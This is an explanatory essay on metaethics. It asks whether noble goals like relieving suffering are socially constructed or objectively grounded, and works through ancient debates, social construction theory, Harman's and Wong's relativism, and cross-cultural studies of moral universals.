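# Whether Noble Goals Are Social Constructs or Have an Objective Ground

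## What the question asks

A noble goal is one that people regard as admirable and worth pursuing for more than the pursuer's own benefit. Relieving suffering, seeking truth and protecting the weak are common examples. Some people think such goals are worth pursuing whatever anyone believes about them, while others think all their worth comes from societies or individuals. This disagreement belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and evaluative claims are about, whether any are true, and how anyone could find out.

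### Nature and convention

In the fourth century BCE, Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that opinions about fine and just actions vary and shift so much that "they may be thought to exist only by convention, and not by nature". He was reporting a dispute that was already about a century old. The Greek word translated here as "fine" is *kalon*, which other translators render as "noble".

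The Greeks framed the question as a dispute between *nomos* and *phusis*. *Phusis* is nature, or how things really are. *Nomos* covers written laws, unwritten laws and the customs a society enforces. The word was at first a dignified one. In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, a poem of about 700 BCE, Zeus lays down the *nomos* that humans, unlike fish and birds, should live by justice. By the fifth century the sophists, professional teachers who toured the Greek cities, were using the same word for mere convention, or "as we might now say, social construction" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Callicles and Thrasymachus*).

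The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011) explains that both sides took nature to be the source of true value. They disagreed about whether morality had nature's authority. Critics of traditional morality argued that it lacked this authority because humans had invented it, so a person may break the rules whenever he can escape the consequences. Defenders answered that morality is itself natural. Protagoras, as Plato portrays him, argued that no city could survive unless its members learned justice and self-restraint, so these virtues complete human nature instead of stunting it. Hippias argued that some unwritten laws hold in every country, and that people could not have created them by agreement because they spoke different languages.

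But people who rejected conventional ideas of justice also appealed to nature. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles dismisses popular ideas of right as "not natural, but only conventional" and argues that by nature the strong may exploit the weak. In *Laws*, an old Athenian complains of teachers who tell the young that the honourable is one thing by nature and another by law, and that justice does not exist in nature at all. All these disputants assumed that a norm must have a basis in nature. A person can reject that assumption and hold that an agreement binds the people who benefit from it, even though they made it up.

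The most famous version of the dispute is in Plato's *The Republic*. Thrasymachus, a sophist, calls justice the advantage of the stronger, because each regime makes laws that suit itself and then declares obedience just. Glaucon offers a less cynical account. The best thing for anyone, he suggests, is to wrong others and get away with it, and the worst is to suffer wrong with no power to retaliate. People who cannot secure the best or avoid the worst agree not to wrong one another, and they call the terms of this agreement justice. To show that they keep it unwillingly, Glaucon tells of Gyges, a shepherd who found a ring that made him invisible, seduced the queen, killed the king and took the throne. Glaucon says that a just man and an unjust man would behave alike if each had such a ring. He does not believe this himself and wants Socrates to refute it.

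Socrates thinks justice is an independent standard that humans did not invent, and by which they can judge their laws and customs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* points out, settling where justice comes from would not settle what it requires. Two people who think justice is a convention can disagree about which conventions count, and two who think it is eternal can disagree about whether it requires respecting others or promoting their happiness.

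Aristotle gives his own answer later in the *Ethics*, in a chapter headed *It is in part natural, in part conventional*. His opponents argue that justice is entirely conventional because whatever is natural is the same everywhere, as fire burns both in Greece and in Persia, while what people count as just varies. Aristotle grants that human justice varies but denies that this makes it entirely conventional. The right hand is naturally the stronger, he says, although anyone's left hand may become equally strong. He accepts that some rules are conventional. Nothing in nature fixes a prisoner's ransom at one mina, for example, but once a city has settled the sum, the amount matters.

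This reply is in some tension with his own definition, which called a thing naturally just if it has the same validity everywhere *and* does not depend on our accepting it. Once he allows that even natural justice can change, only the second condition clearly still applies. Holding everywhere and holding independently of acceptance are separate properties, though the modern word "objective" also fails to distinguish them.

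### Final goals and means

People want most things for the sake of something else. Bridle-making serves riding, in Aristotle's example, and riding serves military strategy, which aims at victory. He argued that such a chain has to stop, because if people chose everything for the sake of some further thing, the series would never end and desire would be "empty and vain". A final goal is one that a person wants for itself. An instrumental goal is a means to something else. (The argument shows at most that each chain ends somewhere. It does not show that they all end in the same place, and Aristotle leaves room for several final ends.)

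People want some things both for themselves and for their results. Glaucon sorts goods into three groups: those people welcome for themselves, such as harmless pleasures; those they want for both reasons, such as sight, knowledge and health; and those they put up with only for the results, such as caring for the sick and making money. But people can want the aim of an activity for itself even when they only put up with the activity. A nurse may take no pleasure in dressing a wound and still want the patient to recover for the patient's own sake.

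Disputes about means are largely factual. Two people who both want fewer children to die from dirty water may disagree about whether to dig wells or lay pipes, and measurement can settle it. The question of objectivity matters most for disputes about final goals, because it is much less clear what could settle them.

A final goal is noble, by Aristotle's definition of the noble in *Rhetoric*, if it is "both desirable for its own sake and also worthy of praise". He counts among noble actions those that aim at something desirable for someone else's sake and those that a man does for his country without thinking of himself.

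An engineer can devote her career to bringing clean water to strangers or to building a monument to her nation's honour. A rich society faces the same choice about how to use its surplus. The water pipes are only a means to the final goal, which is that the strangers live and stay well. The monument might also be partly a means, perhaps to civic unity, but suppose its backers want the honour for its own sake. People have admired both goals, and calling them noble doesn't settle which to choose.

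Frontinus, Rome's water commissioner at the end of the first century CE, drew a similar contrast. In a line quoted in WaterHistory.org's profile *Sextus Julius Frontinus*, he invited readers to compare his city's indispensable aqueducts with "the idle Pyramids", which the pharaohs presumably did not consider idle.

### Four questions in the word "objective"

Suppose somebody tells the engineer that clean water is objectively the better goal. He might mean that it is better regardless of anyone's attitudes, or that it is better for everyone, in every society. He might also mean that she has a reason to pursue it even if she does not care about it, or that people can know it is better. She could accept any one of these claims and still doubt another.

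Dependence on attitudes needs the most careful explanation. The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism about value as the claim that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. By attitudes she means desires, approval and disapproval, and judgements about what is good or what one ought to do. Realists can still accept that some moral truths depend partly on a person's attitudes, as her example of Hitler shows. Hitler was morally depraved, but he would not have been if he had valued peace and universal human rights instead of dictatorial power and genocide. Realists say that, given what he did value, he was depraved no matter what stance he or anyone else takes on the matter, now or after reflection. Philosophers call this stance-independence.

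The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond, which is made of carbon even if everyone believes otherwise. Its price of $1000 is also a fact, but it would change if everyone valued the diamond differently.

The monument is a good test of the distinction because national honour consists largely in what people think of a nation. Aristotle doubted that honour could be the highest good partly because it depends on those who bestow it. Even so, the *worth* of honour need not depend on attitudes. It could be a stance-independent truth that being honoured is worth a great deal, or nothing.

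Anti-realists also do not have to say that thinking a thing good makes it good. On one view that Street describes, what the engineer has reason to do depends on what she would judge in reflective equilibrium, meaning after working her judgements into a stable, coherent whole. So she can be quite wrong today about her own reasons. Anti-realists deny only that any evaluative truth is independent of the *whole* set of attitudes that people hold or would hold on reflection.

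Whether a goal is worth pursuing for everyone is a separate question from whether its worth is objective, although people often use "relative" as the opposite of "objective". The opposite of relative is absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes that different duties apply to different castes because that is simply how the universe is. This person is both a relativist and a realist. Conversely, if the good were whatever one particular god happened to favour, the same things would be good for everyone but would still depend on an attitude. The more familiar kind of relativism ties truth to a society's own standards. Plato's Socrates attributes to Protagoras the view that what seems fine and just to a city is so for that city, as long as the city continues to think so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this view, a citizen who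 condemns infanticide where law and custom allow it is mistaken, but would become right if the city changed its laws.

Some anti-realists base objectivity on agreement between standpoints. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, starts from a person's evaluative standpoint, the full set of her judgements about what she has reason to do. A judgement is correct for her if it survives scrutiny from that standpoint in the light of the facts. In his example, Laura orders bluefin tuna without knowing that the species is endangered. Because she cares about endangered species, she has a reason not to order it, even if she hasn't noticed. On this account, a judgement is fully objective if it follows from every standpoint, however much the standpoints differ. Hopster calls this standpoint-invariance. Objectivity also comes in degrees, and a judgement is more objective the more diverse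 the standpoints that support it.

Hopster's standard of objectivity differs from stance-independence. Suppose every human being, fully informed and coherent, would rank monuments above clean water for strangers. The ranking would then be objective by Hopster's standard, at least among humans, but a realist could still say that everyone was wrong.

The ring of Gyges raises the problem of the person who does not care. Many people think moral demands apply to him anyway, and Hopster borrows the term "practical clout" for this feature. He discusses a version of Caligula who wants to torture people for fun and is assumed to be well informed, imaginative and perfectly coherent. Realists can say that this Caligula is mistaken about what he has reason to do. On the constructivist view that Hopster defends, Caligula judges correctly from his own standpoint, although other people may have excellent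 reasons to stop him. Hopster adds that in the most extreme cases it makes sense not to count such a person as a moral agent. Morality then still binds all moral agents, but partly because the people it fails to bind are no longer counted among them. An engineer who feels nothing for strangers is a milder and much more common case. Someone could even accept that clean water is the better goal whatever anyone thinks, and still wonder whether *she* has any reason to provide it.

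Whether values are objective is also a separate question from whether anyone can know about them. Anyone can learn what a diamond costs, although the price depends on people's attitudes. A realist may believe that there are stance-independent moral truths but that nobody has ever had good grounds for a moral belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and describes a tension between wanting moral facts to be objective and wanting guaranteed access to them, since objective facts are the ones everybody can be mistaken about.

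### The positions

Realists disagree about what kind of facts evaluative facts are. Naturalists identify them with natural facts, such as facts about wellbeing, much as chemists identify water with H₂O. Non-naturalists think evaluative facts are not reducible to natural facts of any kind.

Anti-realists disagree about what to deny. Expressivists deny that moral statements describe facts. A. J. Ayer, an early defender of this kind of view, held that "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Error theorists think moral statements are meant to describe objective facts but fail to, much as an atheist thinks statements about God's love fail. Relativists, constructivists and subjectivists accept moral truths but think they depend on attitudes. For relativists, these are the attitudes of a society; for constructivists, those that result from a specified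 procedure of reasoning or agreement; and for subjectivists, those of an individual. The table gives each position in its usual form.

| Position | Is a goal's worth stance-independent? | Does it hold for everyone? | Does it bind people who do not care? | Can people know it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | Yes | Usually yes | Usually yes | Usually yes, by reflection |
| Naturalist realism | Yes | Usually yes | Disputed | Yes, partly by observation |
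| Relativism | No | No, it varies by society | By their society's standards, yes | Yes, by learning the standards |
| Constructivism | No | Yes on some versions; on others only where standpoints agree | Yes, if it follows from the procedure | Yes, by working through the procedure |
| Subjectivism | No | Only where attitudes coincide | Only if their own idealised attitudes favour it | Yes, though people can misjudge themselves |
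| Expressivism | No such fact to describe | Speakers can apply their attitude to everyone | Speakers can condemn the indifferent | Disputed |
| Error theory | No goal has such worth | No | No | There is nothing to know |

Naturalists are not always realists. Someone who says that goodness is whatever a person approves of equates it with a natural fact that psychologists could study, but also makes value depend on attitudes. A naturalist belongs in the realist row only if she thinks that natural facts, such as whether the strangers' children live, would make a goal worthwhile even if nobody cared.

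## What it means for a goal to be socially constructed

People who call a goal "socially constructed" are often repeating the sophists' claim that justice exists only by convention, and the modern phrase is no clearer than the Greek one. They may mean that a society got people to pursue the goal, that the goal could not exist without certain social practices, or that its worth comes from a society's approval. If a critic tells the engineer that her devotion to clean water is a social construct, she can agree that her upbringing produced it and still be a realist, because realism is a view about what clean water is worth, not about how she came to care about it.

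### Causal and constitutive construction

The philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguishes two kinds of social construction. A thing is *causally* constructed if social factors helped bring it into existence or make it the way it is. It is *constitutively* constructed if defining it requires referring to social factors. Seedless grapes are causally constructed because growers bred them for the market, but what makes a grape seedless is its anatomy. Landlords are constitutively constructed because a person is a landlord only by standing in a certain relation to tenants under a system of property. If all such systems vanished, there would be no landlords, though there would still be seedless grapes.

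Haslanger applied the distinction to gender. Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, quotes her view that the definition of gender refers to "a broad network of social relations", not just to anatomy. Other philosophers have since argued that constitutive construction matters more for social justice. Marques (2017), in *The Relevance of Causal Social Construction*, disagrees, partly because anyone who wants to end discrimination needs to know what causes it. Likewise, a person who wants more engineers to care about strangers' water should find out what made this engineer care.

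Hacking adds that writers often say a thing is constructed when they mean the *idea* of it. His example is a book on the social construction of women refugees. The book is about the classification "woman refugee", which lawyers, officials, activists and the women themselves developed in Canada. It would be silly to write a book just to show that social events make women refugees, since war and persecution obviously drive them from their homes. The classification then affects the people it covers. A woman who fails to qualify may face deportation, so she learns which characteristics she has to establish.

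### Institutional facts

*Social Ontology* (Searle, 2006) explains how a thing can consist in social practice and still be a hard fact. Searle imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall keeps people out because it is high and solid. It crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step over, but people still treat the line as a boundary, so it still keeps them out. The stones now have what Searle calls a status function, a job they can do only because people collectively accept that they have a certain status.

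Searle's formula for such facts is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper from the right printing works counts as twenty dollars in the United States. The rules can build on one another. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, and making the promise counts as entering a contract. Searle later conceded that there need not be a physical X. The law can create a corporation without any object being the corporation, and people can play chess blindfold, without a board or pieces.

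Status functions matter because they carry rights and duties. Someone who accepts that a field belongs to her neighbour accepts that she has a reason to keep off it, even if she would like to cross. Searle calls this a desire-independent reason for action, and thinks human society could not exist without such reasons.

Assigning people a status that carries duties looks like a way for a society to create obligations that bind even those who do not care. In a slave-owning society, for example, some people count as slaves, and that status carries a duty to obey. The institution does assign them this duty, but Searle's formula cannot settle whether they have any genuine reason to obey.

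### Money, chess, honour, rights and pain

Money is constructed causally, because governments and banks created it, and constitutively, because banknotes would be only paper if everyone stopped accepting them. Chess consists in its rules, but the rules have consequences that nobody chose. Players have to discover whether White can force checkmate from a given position, and they can all be wrong. But they cannot discover from the rules whether winning at chess is worth the years of practice it takes.

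Chivalric honour was largely a knight's standing among other knights, who considered some acts glorious and others, such as fleeing a battle, disgraceful. A modern admirer can be brave and keep his word, but he cannot win a knight's honour, because the people who could have conferred it are dead. Courage has outlasted the code because being brave doesn't consist in being well regarded. So the claim that chivalry was a construct may be true of its honour but not of the courage that knights valued.

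"Human rights" can mean legal rights or moral ones. Legal human rights consist in treaties, courts and laws, and nobody had them before these existed. But the United Nations' Universal Declaration of 1948 speaks of recognising rights that people already have. If such moral rights exist, societies constructed only the idea of them and the institutions that protect them. A relativist will answer that moral rights, too, consist in a society's standards. Haslanger's definitions don't settle which view is right, but they show where the two disagree.

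Pain depends on minds, because it exists only when someone feels it, but it does not depend on social practice. A castaway with a broken leg is in pain even if his society no longer exists. Societies cause much pain, influence how people express it and build the hospitals that treat it, but the pain itself is none of these things.

Freedom from cholera, like the relief of pain, doesn't consist in social relations, while national honour, like a knight's honour, at least partly does. This difference doesn't make freedom from cholera the objectively better goal. Friendship also consists partly in social relations, and Searle classes it as an institutional fact because it carries obligations, but few people think this makes it worth less than a warm bath.

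### Constructed things can be real, stubborn and well designed

Constructed things can be real and binding, though people often say "only a construct" as if they were unreal or optional. In Hacking's example, a rent of $850 due on the first of the month exists only because of human institutions, but the tenant's opinion of it doesn't change what he owes. Haslanger holds that social structures are real because they influence what people do. Filosofisk supplement's *Sally Haslanger and Metaphysical Realism* compares them to ruts in a road, which guide cars by making it hard to drive anywhere else.

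Constructed things can also be hard to change. Hacking argues that anorexia must be partly a social construction because it flourishes only in some places and periods, yet he reported in 1999 that none of its many treatments worked reliably. Short-sightedness, by contrast, is a condition of the eyeball, and glasses correct it.

Institutions can also be better or worse designed. Searle cites the economist Hernando de Soto's observation that in countries such as Egypt many people hold land without title deeds. Their neighbours accept that the land is theirs, but banks will not let them borrow against it to invest. Searle thinks the limited liability company was as important an invention as the steam engine, because it lets people trade through a "fictitious person" without being personally liable for its debts. He judges these designs by how much they increase people's power to act, and someone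 with a different standard might rank them differently.

Societies can also deliberately change what they honour. Frontinus was doing something like this when he tried to win aqueducts some of the admiration people gave to pyramids.

### What people want to show by saying it

Hacking noticed that nobody writes books on the social construction of banks or the Federal Reserve, because everyone already knows that people set them up. Calling something socially constructed has a point only when people take it for granted and it seems inevitable. The claim is then that it need not have existed, or need not be as it is. *What is social construction?* (TLS, 2001), by the philosopher Paul Boghossian, similarly describes a socially constructed thing as one that we built, where a society with other needs or values might have built something else.

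According to Hacking, most enthusiasts for the phrase go further and argue that the thing is bad as it is, and often that we would be much better off if we abolished or transformed it. He distinguishes several degrees of commitment. A historian may only trace how the thing arose. An ironist thinks it could have been otherwise but that we are stuck with it for now. Reformers want to improve it, and revolutionaries set about changing the world. Others want to "unmask" it, a term from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. For Mannheim, unmasking an idea means exposing the interests it serves so that it loses its hold on people, without trying to refute it.

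Even if something could have been different, that alone is no reason to think it is bad. The alphabet, for example, could have been different. A critic who says we would be better off without the cult of national honour also relies on a standard of "better", which presumably has its own social history.

### From "society made it" to "it has no authority"

Some people draw a more sweeping conclusion about their own goals. A goal has authority over a person, in the relevant sense, if she has a reason to pursue it that does not lapse when she stops wanting to. The argument then goes:

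1. Society constructed this goal.
2. If society constructed a goal, it has no authority over me.
3. So this goal has no authority over me.

If premise 1 means that social causes led the engineer to adopt the goal, then it is true of nearly every goal anyone has, but premise 2 is false. Her teachers also caused her to believe that dirty water spreads cholera, and the belief is no less justified for that. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for confusing where a belief or goal came from with whether anything supports it. The argument would also apply if she gave up on the strangers to pursue a comfortable life, because her society taught her to value that too.

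Premise 1 could instead mean that the goal consists in social practice. This is true of national honour but false of the strangers' health. Premise 2 is doubtful even for goals that do consist in social practice. A driver who knows that driving on the left is only a convention still has an excellent reason to keep left. Aristotle made a similar point about the prisoner's ransom.

The argument is more likely to succeed in two other forms. In one, the critic argues that the goal's *worth* consists in social approval, and that approval alone gives nobody a reason to pursue it. The critic would need to defend both claims. The first is anti-realism about the goal, which an account of the goal's origins does not establish.

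In the other, he argues that whatever caused her to value the goal had nothing to do with whether it is worth pursuing, and that she has no other grounds for valuing it. Suppose she admires monuments only because of her schoolbooks, and she learns that monument builders paid for the books to win business. Monuments might still be worthwhile, but she would need new evidence to think so. This is a debunking argument, and its strength depends on how she came to value the goal and what other grounds she has. The most ambitious debunkers appeal to evolution. When she asks herself why the strangers' water matters, she can point to dying children, and the critic must explain why that is not a ground.

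### Morality as a bargain

Relativists draw almost the opposite conclusion from the social origin of morality. They think moral authority comes from a society's standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* lists Gilbert Harman and David Wong as the view's most prominent contemporary defenders, and both defend more careful versions than the one Plato's Socrates attributes to Protagoras.

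Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, finds it implausible that an act is wrong whenever some person or group thinks it is. He also counts moral variation as relativism only when no more basic demand explains the difference, which excludes much of it. For example, Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, but both fall under a more basic rule to follow local law and custom.

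Harman sets out his positive theory in a 1975 paper, published in Spanish in *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman, 2015). He argues that morality arises when people reach an implicit agreement about how to treat one another. People agree, in his sense, when each intends to keep to certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well, so no ceremony or contract is needed. An act is wrong only in relation to some such agreement, just as a dog is large only in comparison with some class of dogs.

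He applies this only to what he calls inner judgements, such as "she ought to do it" and "it was wrong of him to do that". He writes the moral "ought" as a relation with four terms, Ought(A, D, C, M). It means roughly that if agent A has motivating attitudes M, then given considerations C, the best reasons support A's doing act D. People rarely mention M, because they usually assume that the speaker, the agent and the audience share it.

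Harman imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. The employee has orders to kill a bank manager named Ortcutt. We can call the employee a criminal and send the police after him. But Harman thinks it is a misuse of language to say that he *ought not* to kill Ortcutt, since that implies he has reasons not to kill him, which he does not have.

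In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, Lomasky replies that telling the killer he ought not to kill Ortcutt is pointless but meaningful. The killer would understand someone who told him that he ought to kill Ortcutt, so the denial must make sense too. Saying "he ought not to do it" to a third person who is wavering about the case might also do some good. This reply weakens Harman's evidence from language, but does not challenge his assumption that reasons for action come from a person's own goals, desires and intentions. Harman acknowledges that he assumes this without arguing for it.

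Harman's best evidence for the bargain is a puzzle about harming and helping. Most people think doctors should save as many patients as they can, but also that a doctor must not cut up one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Harman argues that if morality grew out of sympathy, it would be hard to explain why the duty not to harm is so much stronger than the duty to help. A bargain between people of unequal power would explain it. Everyone, rich or poor, strong or weak, gains if people refrain from harming each other. But under a strong duty to help, the rich and strong would provide most of the help and get little back, so they resist it, and the parties settle on a weaker one. Harman stresses that he is explaining this feature of morality, not endorsing it.

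*Justice and Moral Bargaining* (Harman, 1983) compares the process to two people rowing a boat, an example from David Hume. Without needing to speak, the rowers adjust to each other until they row at the same rate, usually between the rates each would prefer.

Lomasky raises three objections. The first is that self-interested rich people would refuse even a weak duty to help, yet most of us think there is one. The second, which he credits to Christopher New, is that a strong but poor man has little to fear from a weak but rich neighbour and could take his wealth, so he gains nothing from a rule against harm. The third is that a theory of natural rights in the style of John Locke also explains why harming people is worse than failing to help them. Each person has his own life to live, and harming him interferes with it in a way that failing to help does not.

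The first two objections seem answerable. Poor people can withhold their labour or rebel, so the rich have a reason to concede something, and a strong man has to sleep and may face several weak men at once. The Lockean alternative is harder for Harman to dismiss, because if both theories predict the asymmetry, the asymmetry is not much evidence for either. Explaining the origin of a belief also doesn't settle whether it is justified, since bargaining could have produced our *belief* that harming is worse while something else made the belief true.

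Protecting the weak is a standard example of a noble goal, but it is hard to explain as the result of a bargain, because the weak have the least to bargain with. Harman faces a similar problem with animals, which cannot bargain at all. He says that our concern for them comes from a wish for coherence, since it would be arbitrary to avoid cruelty to people but not to animals. He adds that this explains why that concern is so feeble and wavering.

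### Wong's limits on morality

Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, also denies that there is a single true morality. He argues that the absence of one is part of the best explanation of the hardest moral disagreements, such as those between traditions that prize relationships and community and traditions that prize individual autonomy and rights. But he thinks a morality must meet certain conditions to be adequate. According to a review of his 2006 book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that the function of morality is to sustain social cooperation and help individuals flourish, and that human nature limits the ways of doing this. People have physical and social needs and a need for knowledge, and their motives range from selfish to altruistic. Because self-interest is so strong, every adequate morality must include some norm of reciprocity,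 so that people return good for good.

On this view, a code that left its members starving, or forbade them to repay a kindness, would be a bad morality even if everybody accepted it. Several different codes could still be adequate, and Wong thinks none of them is the single true morality.

The view relies heavily on the word "function". Searle argues, though he admits that many disagree, that functions always depend on what somebody values. We say that the heart's function is to pump blood because we value survival; if we cared most about glorifying God with thumping noises, its function would be to thump. If Searle is right, to say that morality exists for the sake of cooperation and flourishing is already to value them, and a critic can ask whether their worth is stance-independent. If it is, Wong's theory is partly realist; if it isn't, his limits bind only people who care about what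 those limits protect. Wong can reply that nearly everyone does care, since cooperation and flourishing are human needs. But a morality could help slave owners cooperate and flourish, so much also depends on whose flourishing counts.

### The reformer, the choice of society and tolerance

The simple view that whatever a society approves is right fails because it implies that every reformer, such as a citizen who condemns infanticide where it is accepted, is mistaken until her society agrees with her. Harman answers this objection by arguing that a society can follow its own principles and still be unjust, because people can use some of the principles they accept to criticise other principles.

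Harman imagines two societies with hereditary slavery. In the first, everyone accepts slavery, including the slaves, but other parts of the society's moral agreement, together with the facts, count against it. A myth that slaves are subhuman hides the conflict. A reformer who exposes the myth would be right, by the society's own standards, to say that owners ought to free their slaves. In the second society, nothing in the agreement counts against slavery. Outsiders can still call that society unjust and slavery a bad thing, but Harman thinks it would be inappropriate to say that its slave owners acted wrongly. He doubts that such a society is likely, because it is arbitrary to treat people differently according to whether they were born slave or free. But he also says that the pull of coherence can be resisted, and that inertia and self-interest work against it.

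Harman can account for reformers who appeal to principles their neighbours already hold, as many do. His account is less helpful to a reformer whose society practises slavery without violating its own principles. She can reject slavery by her own standards and work for a new agreement, but she can't say, as a realist can, that the slave owners were mistaken all along, in that they had moral reasons to stop. Whether this counts against Harman depends on how confident one is that such slave owners were mistaken, and most people are very confident.

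A second difficulty is that people belong to many groups at once. The engineer has a country, a profession, perhaps a church, and colleagues abroad, and Kagan, in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, notes that a relativist may allow codes to vary between groups within a society. Harman replies that the context of a remark shows which standards the speaker has in mind. In one of his examples, a spy whose friend has discovered him might say, "As a citizen you ought to turn me in, but I hope you don't." This explains how people talk but doesn't help the friend decide whether to act as a citizen or as a friend. Harman would presumably tell the friend to look for the most coherent way of fitting his intentions together. But then what the friend ought to do depends on his own attitudes, and society is only one influence on those, which moves the theory some way towards subjectivism.

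Relativism does not imply that everyone should be tolerant, although many people like it because they think it does. They reason that if no morality is true for everyone, nobody should impose theirs on others, but that conclusion is itself a moral claim about everyone. Critics have often defined relativism as the view that there are no universal moral principles and that everyone ought to follow the principles of their own group, which makes it inconsistent. Harman rejects this definition. A consistent relativist should say that tolerance is right relative to codes that require it, and that conquest may be right relative to a code that glorifies it.

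Relativists can still argue for tolerance by adding a moral premise, such as that people should not interfere with others unless they can justify it in terms those others could accept. Relativism would make such justifications harder to find. But the argument then depends largely on the added premise, which non-relativists can accept too. Relativists also don't have to tolerate everything. Hacking recalls that Paul Feyerabend, the philosopher famous for the slogan "anything goes", ended by urging people to take a stand against oppression anywhere.

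### Pipes or a monument

Harman would tell the engineer to look at the agreements she actually takes part in. She will probably find a strong duty not to poison anyone's river and a much weaker one to bring strangers clean water. If her community admires people who do more than their duty, the water project is noble by the community's standards. If it most admires those who glorify the nation, the monument is nobler by those standards, though she may be able to show her neighbours that their other principles favour the water project.

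The rich society is in a harder position because it can change the standards it judges by. Wong would rule out moral codes that fail to meet its members' needs or to keep them cooperating, but a society could meet both conditions and still spend its surplus on the monument, especially if the strangers live far away and have nothing to trade. Its members might notice that they pay whatever it takes to keep their own children's water clean, and be unable to name a difference they care about between their children and the strangers' children. They would then have a reason of their own to build the pipes. If they think citizenship is a sufficient difference, and still think so after reflection, Harman can call the result unjust by his own standards, but he can't say they ought to have chosen otherwise.

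## What agreement, disagreement and change across societies show

Around 200 CE the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus noted that some people think a thing good and others think it bad, and concluded that "there is nothing by nature good or bad". Many people still reason this way when they learn that some societies honour a man for avenging an insult and others for forgiving it. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, considers a simple version of the argument, which says that because the ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible and we do not, there is no objective truth about slavery. He replies that this shows only that there is no truth about slavery *that everyone has always accepted*. The Greeks may have been wrong. Dirty water spread cholera even when doctors disagreed about whether it did.

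### Mackie's argument

The philosopher J. L. Mackie, an error theorist, knew that disagreement alone proves nothing, and in 1977 he offered a subtler argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), he contrasted ethics with science, where people disagree because they are speculating from inadequate evidence. Mackie thought moral disagreement had a different source. People approve of monogamy, he suggested, because they live monogamously. They don't live monogamously because they have seen that it is right. Philosophers usually read him as making an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning by which a doctor works back from symptoms to a disease:

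1. Moral codes differ widely between societies, between periods and between groups within a society.
2. The best explanation is that moral beliefs reflect people's ways of life, and not better or worse perceptions of objective values.
3. So moral beliefs probably reflect ways of life and not objective values.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is only about beliefs. A realist could accept it and say that there are moral truths our beliefs fail to reflect. Enoch thinks this would be a last resort, because it leaves the realist with truths that nobody can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people might approve of monogamy because they practise it, whether or not monogamy is better, so Mackie's explanation is neutral about whether moral facts exist. If his explanation is right, realists lose a possible source of support, but realism could still be true.

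The anti-realist needs a premise that connects truth with agreement to reach a stronger conclusion. The philosopher David Wiggins supplied the premise that if something is true, people in favourable circumstances will tend to converge on it. Disagreement between ignorant or biased people then counts for little against realism, but disagreement that persists among well-informed, unbiased and careful people would count against it. Philosophers call this second kind radical disagreement, and how much of it exists is largely an empirical question.

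### What nearly all societies approve of

John Locke claimed in 1690 that almost every moral principle is disregarded or condemned by some whole society. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested claims of this kind in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* They hold that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicted that every society would approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

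They used the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, and a sample of 60 societies that anthropologists had chosen to represent humanity as widely as possible. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material, some of it by an ethnographer who had lived there for over a year and knew the language. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and coders recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one.

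Curry and colleagues did not find evidence of all seven values in all 60 societies. They found an average of 4.4 per society, and fair division in only nine. They attribute many of the gaps to thin records, since they found more values in societies whose records had more paragraphs. But they found no condemnation of these values, which counts strongly against Locke.

The agreement is less impressive because the categories are so broad. Coders counted both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises as reciprocity, so a society that favoured revenge and one that favoured forgiveness would both have counted as approving of it. Nearly every society respected property, but societies differed over who could own what, and some allowed people to own other people. The coding rules also slightly favoured positive results, because a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property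 rights" counted as approval.

The researchers could not measure how strongly people held these values or which they put first, but they had the impression that societies ranked them differently. Some put family before group, others did the reverse, and in some the duty of revenge outweighed the peace of the community. David Wong, who thinks several moral codes can fall within the limits of an adequate morality, doubts, in a comment on the study, that every serious conflict between values has a uniquely correct resolution. He cites two thinkers who valued both family and justice. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict.

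In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies. They compiled lists of words associated with each behaviour, such as "clan" for family and "ownership" for property, and used a computer to count those words in 9,653 paragraphs. For each value, the table shows the share of societies in which human coders found it and the share predicted from the word counts.

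| Behaviour | Human coders, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocating | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (word counts add generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Dividing resources fairly | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

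The word counts agreed with the human coders on about 80% of paragraphs. Only 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs that people had already coded concerned the value of helping family, so a program that flagged none would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual program flagged 579 paragraphs, 110 of them correctly. That is still far better than chance, and Alfano and colleagues infer from the program's similar scores for both groups of societies that the true figures are similar too.

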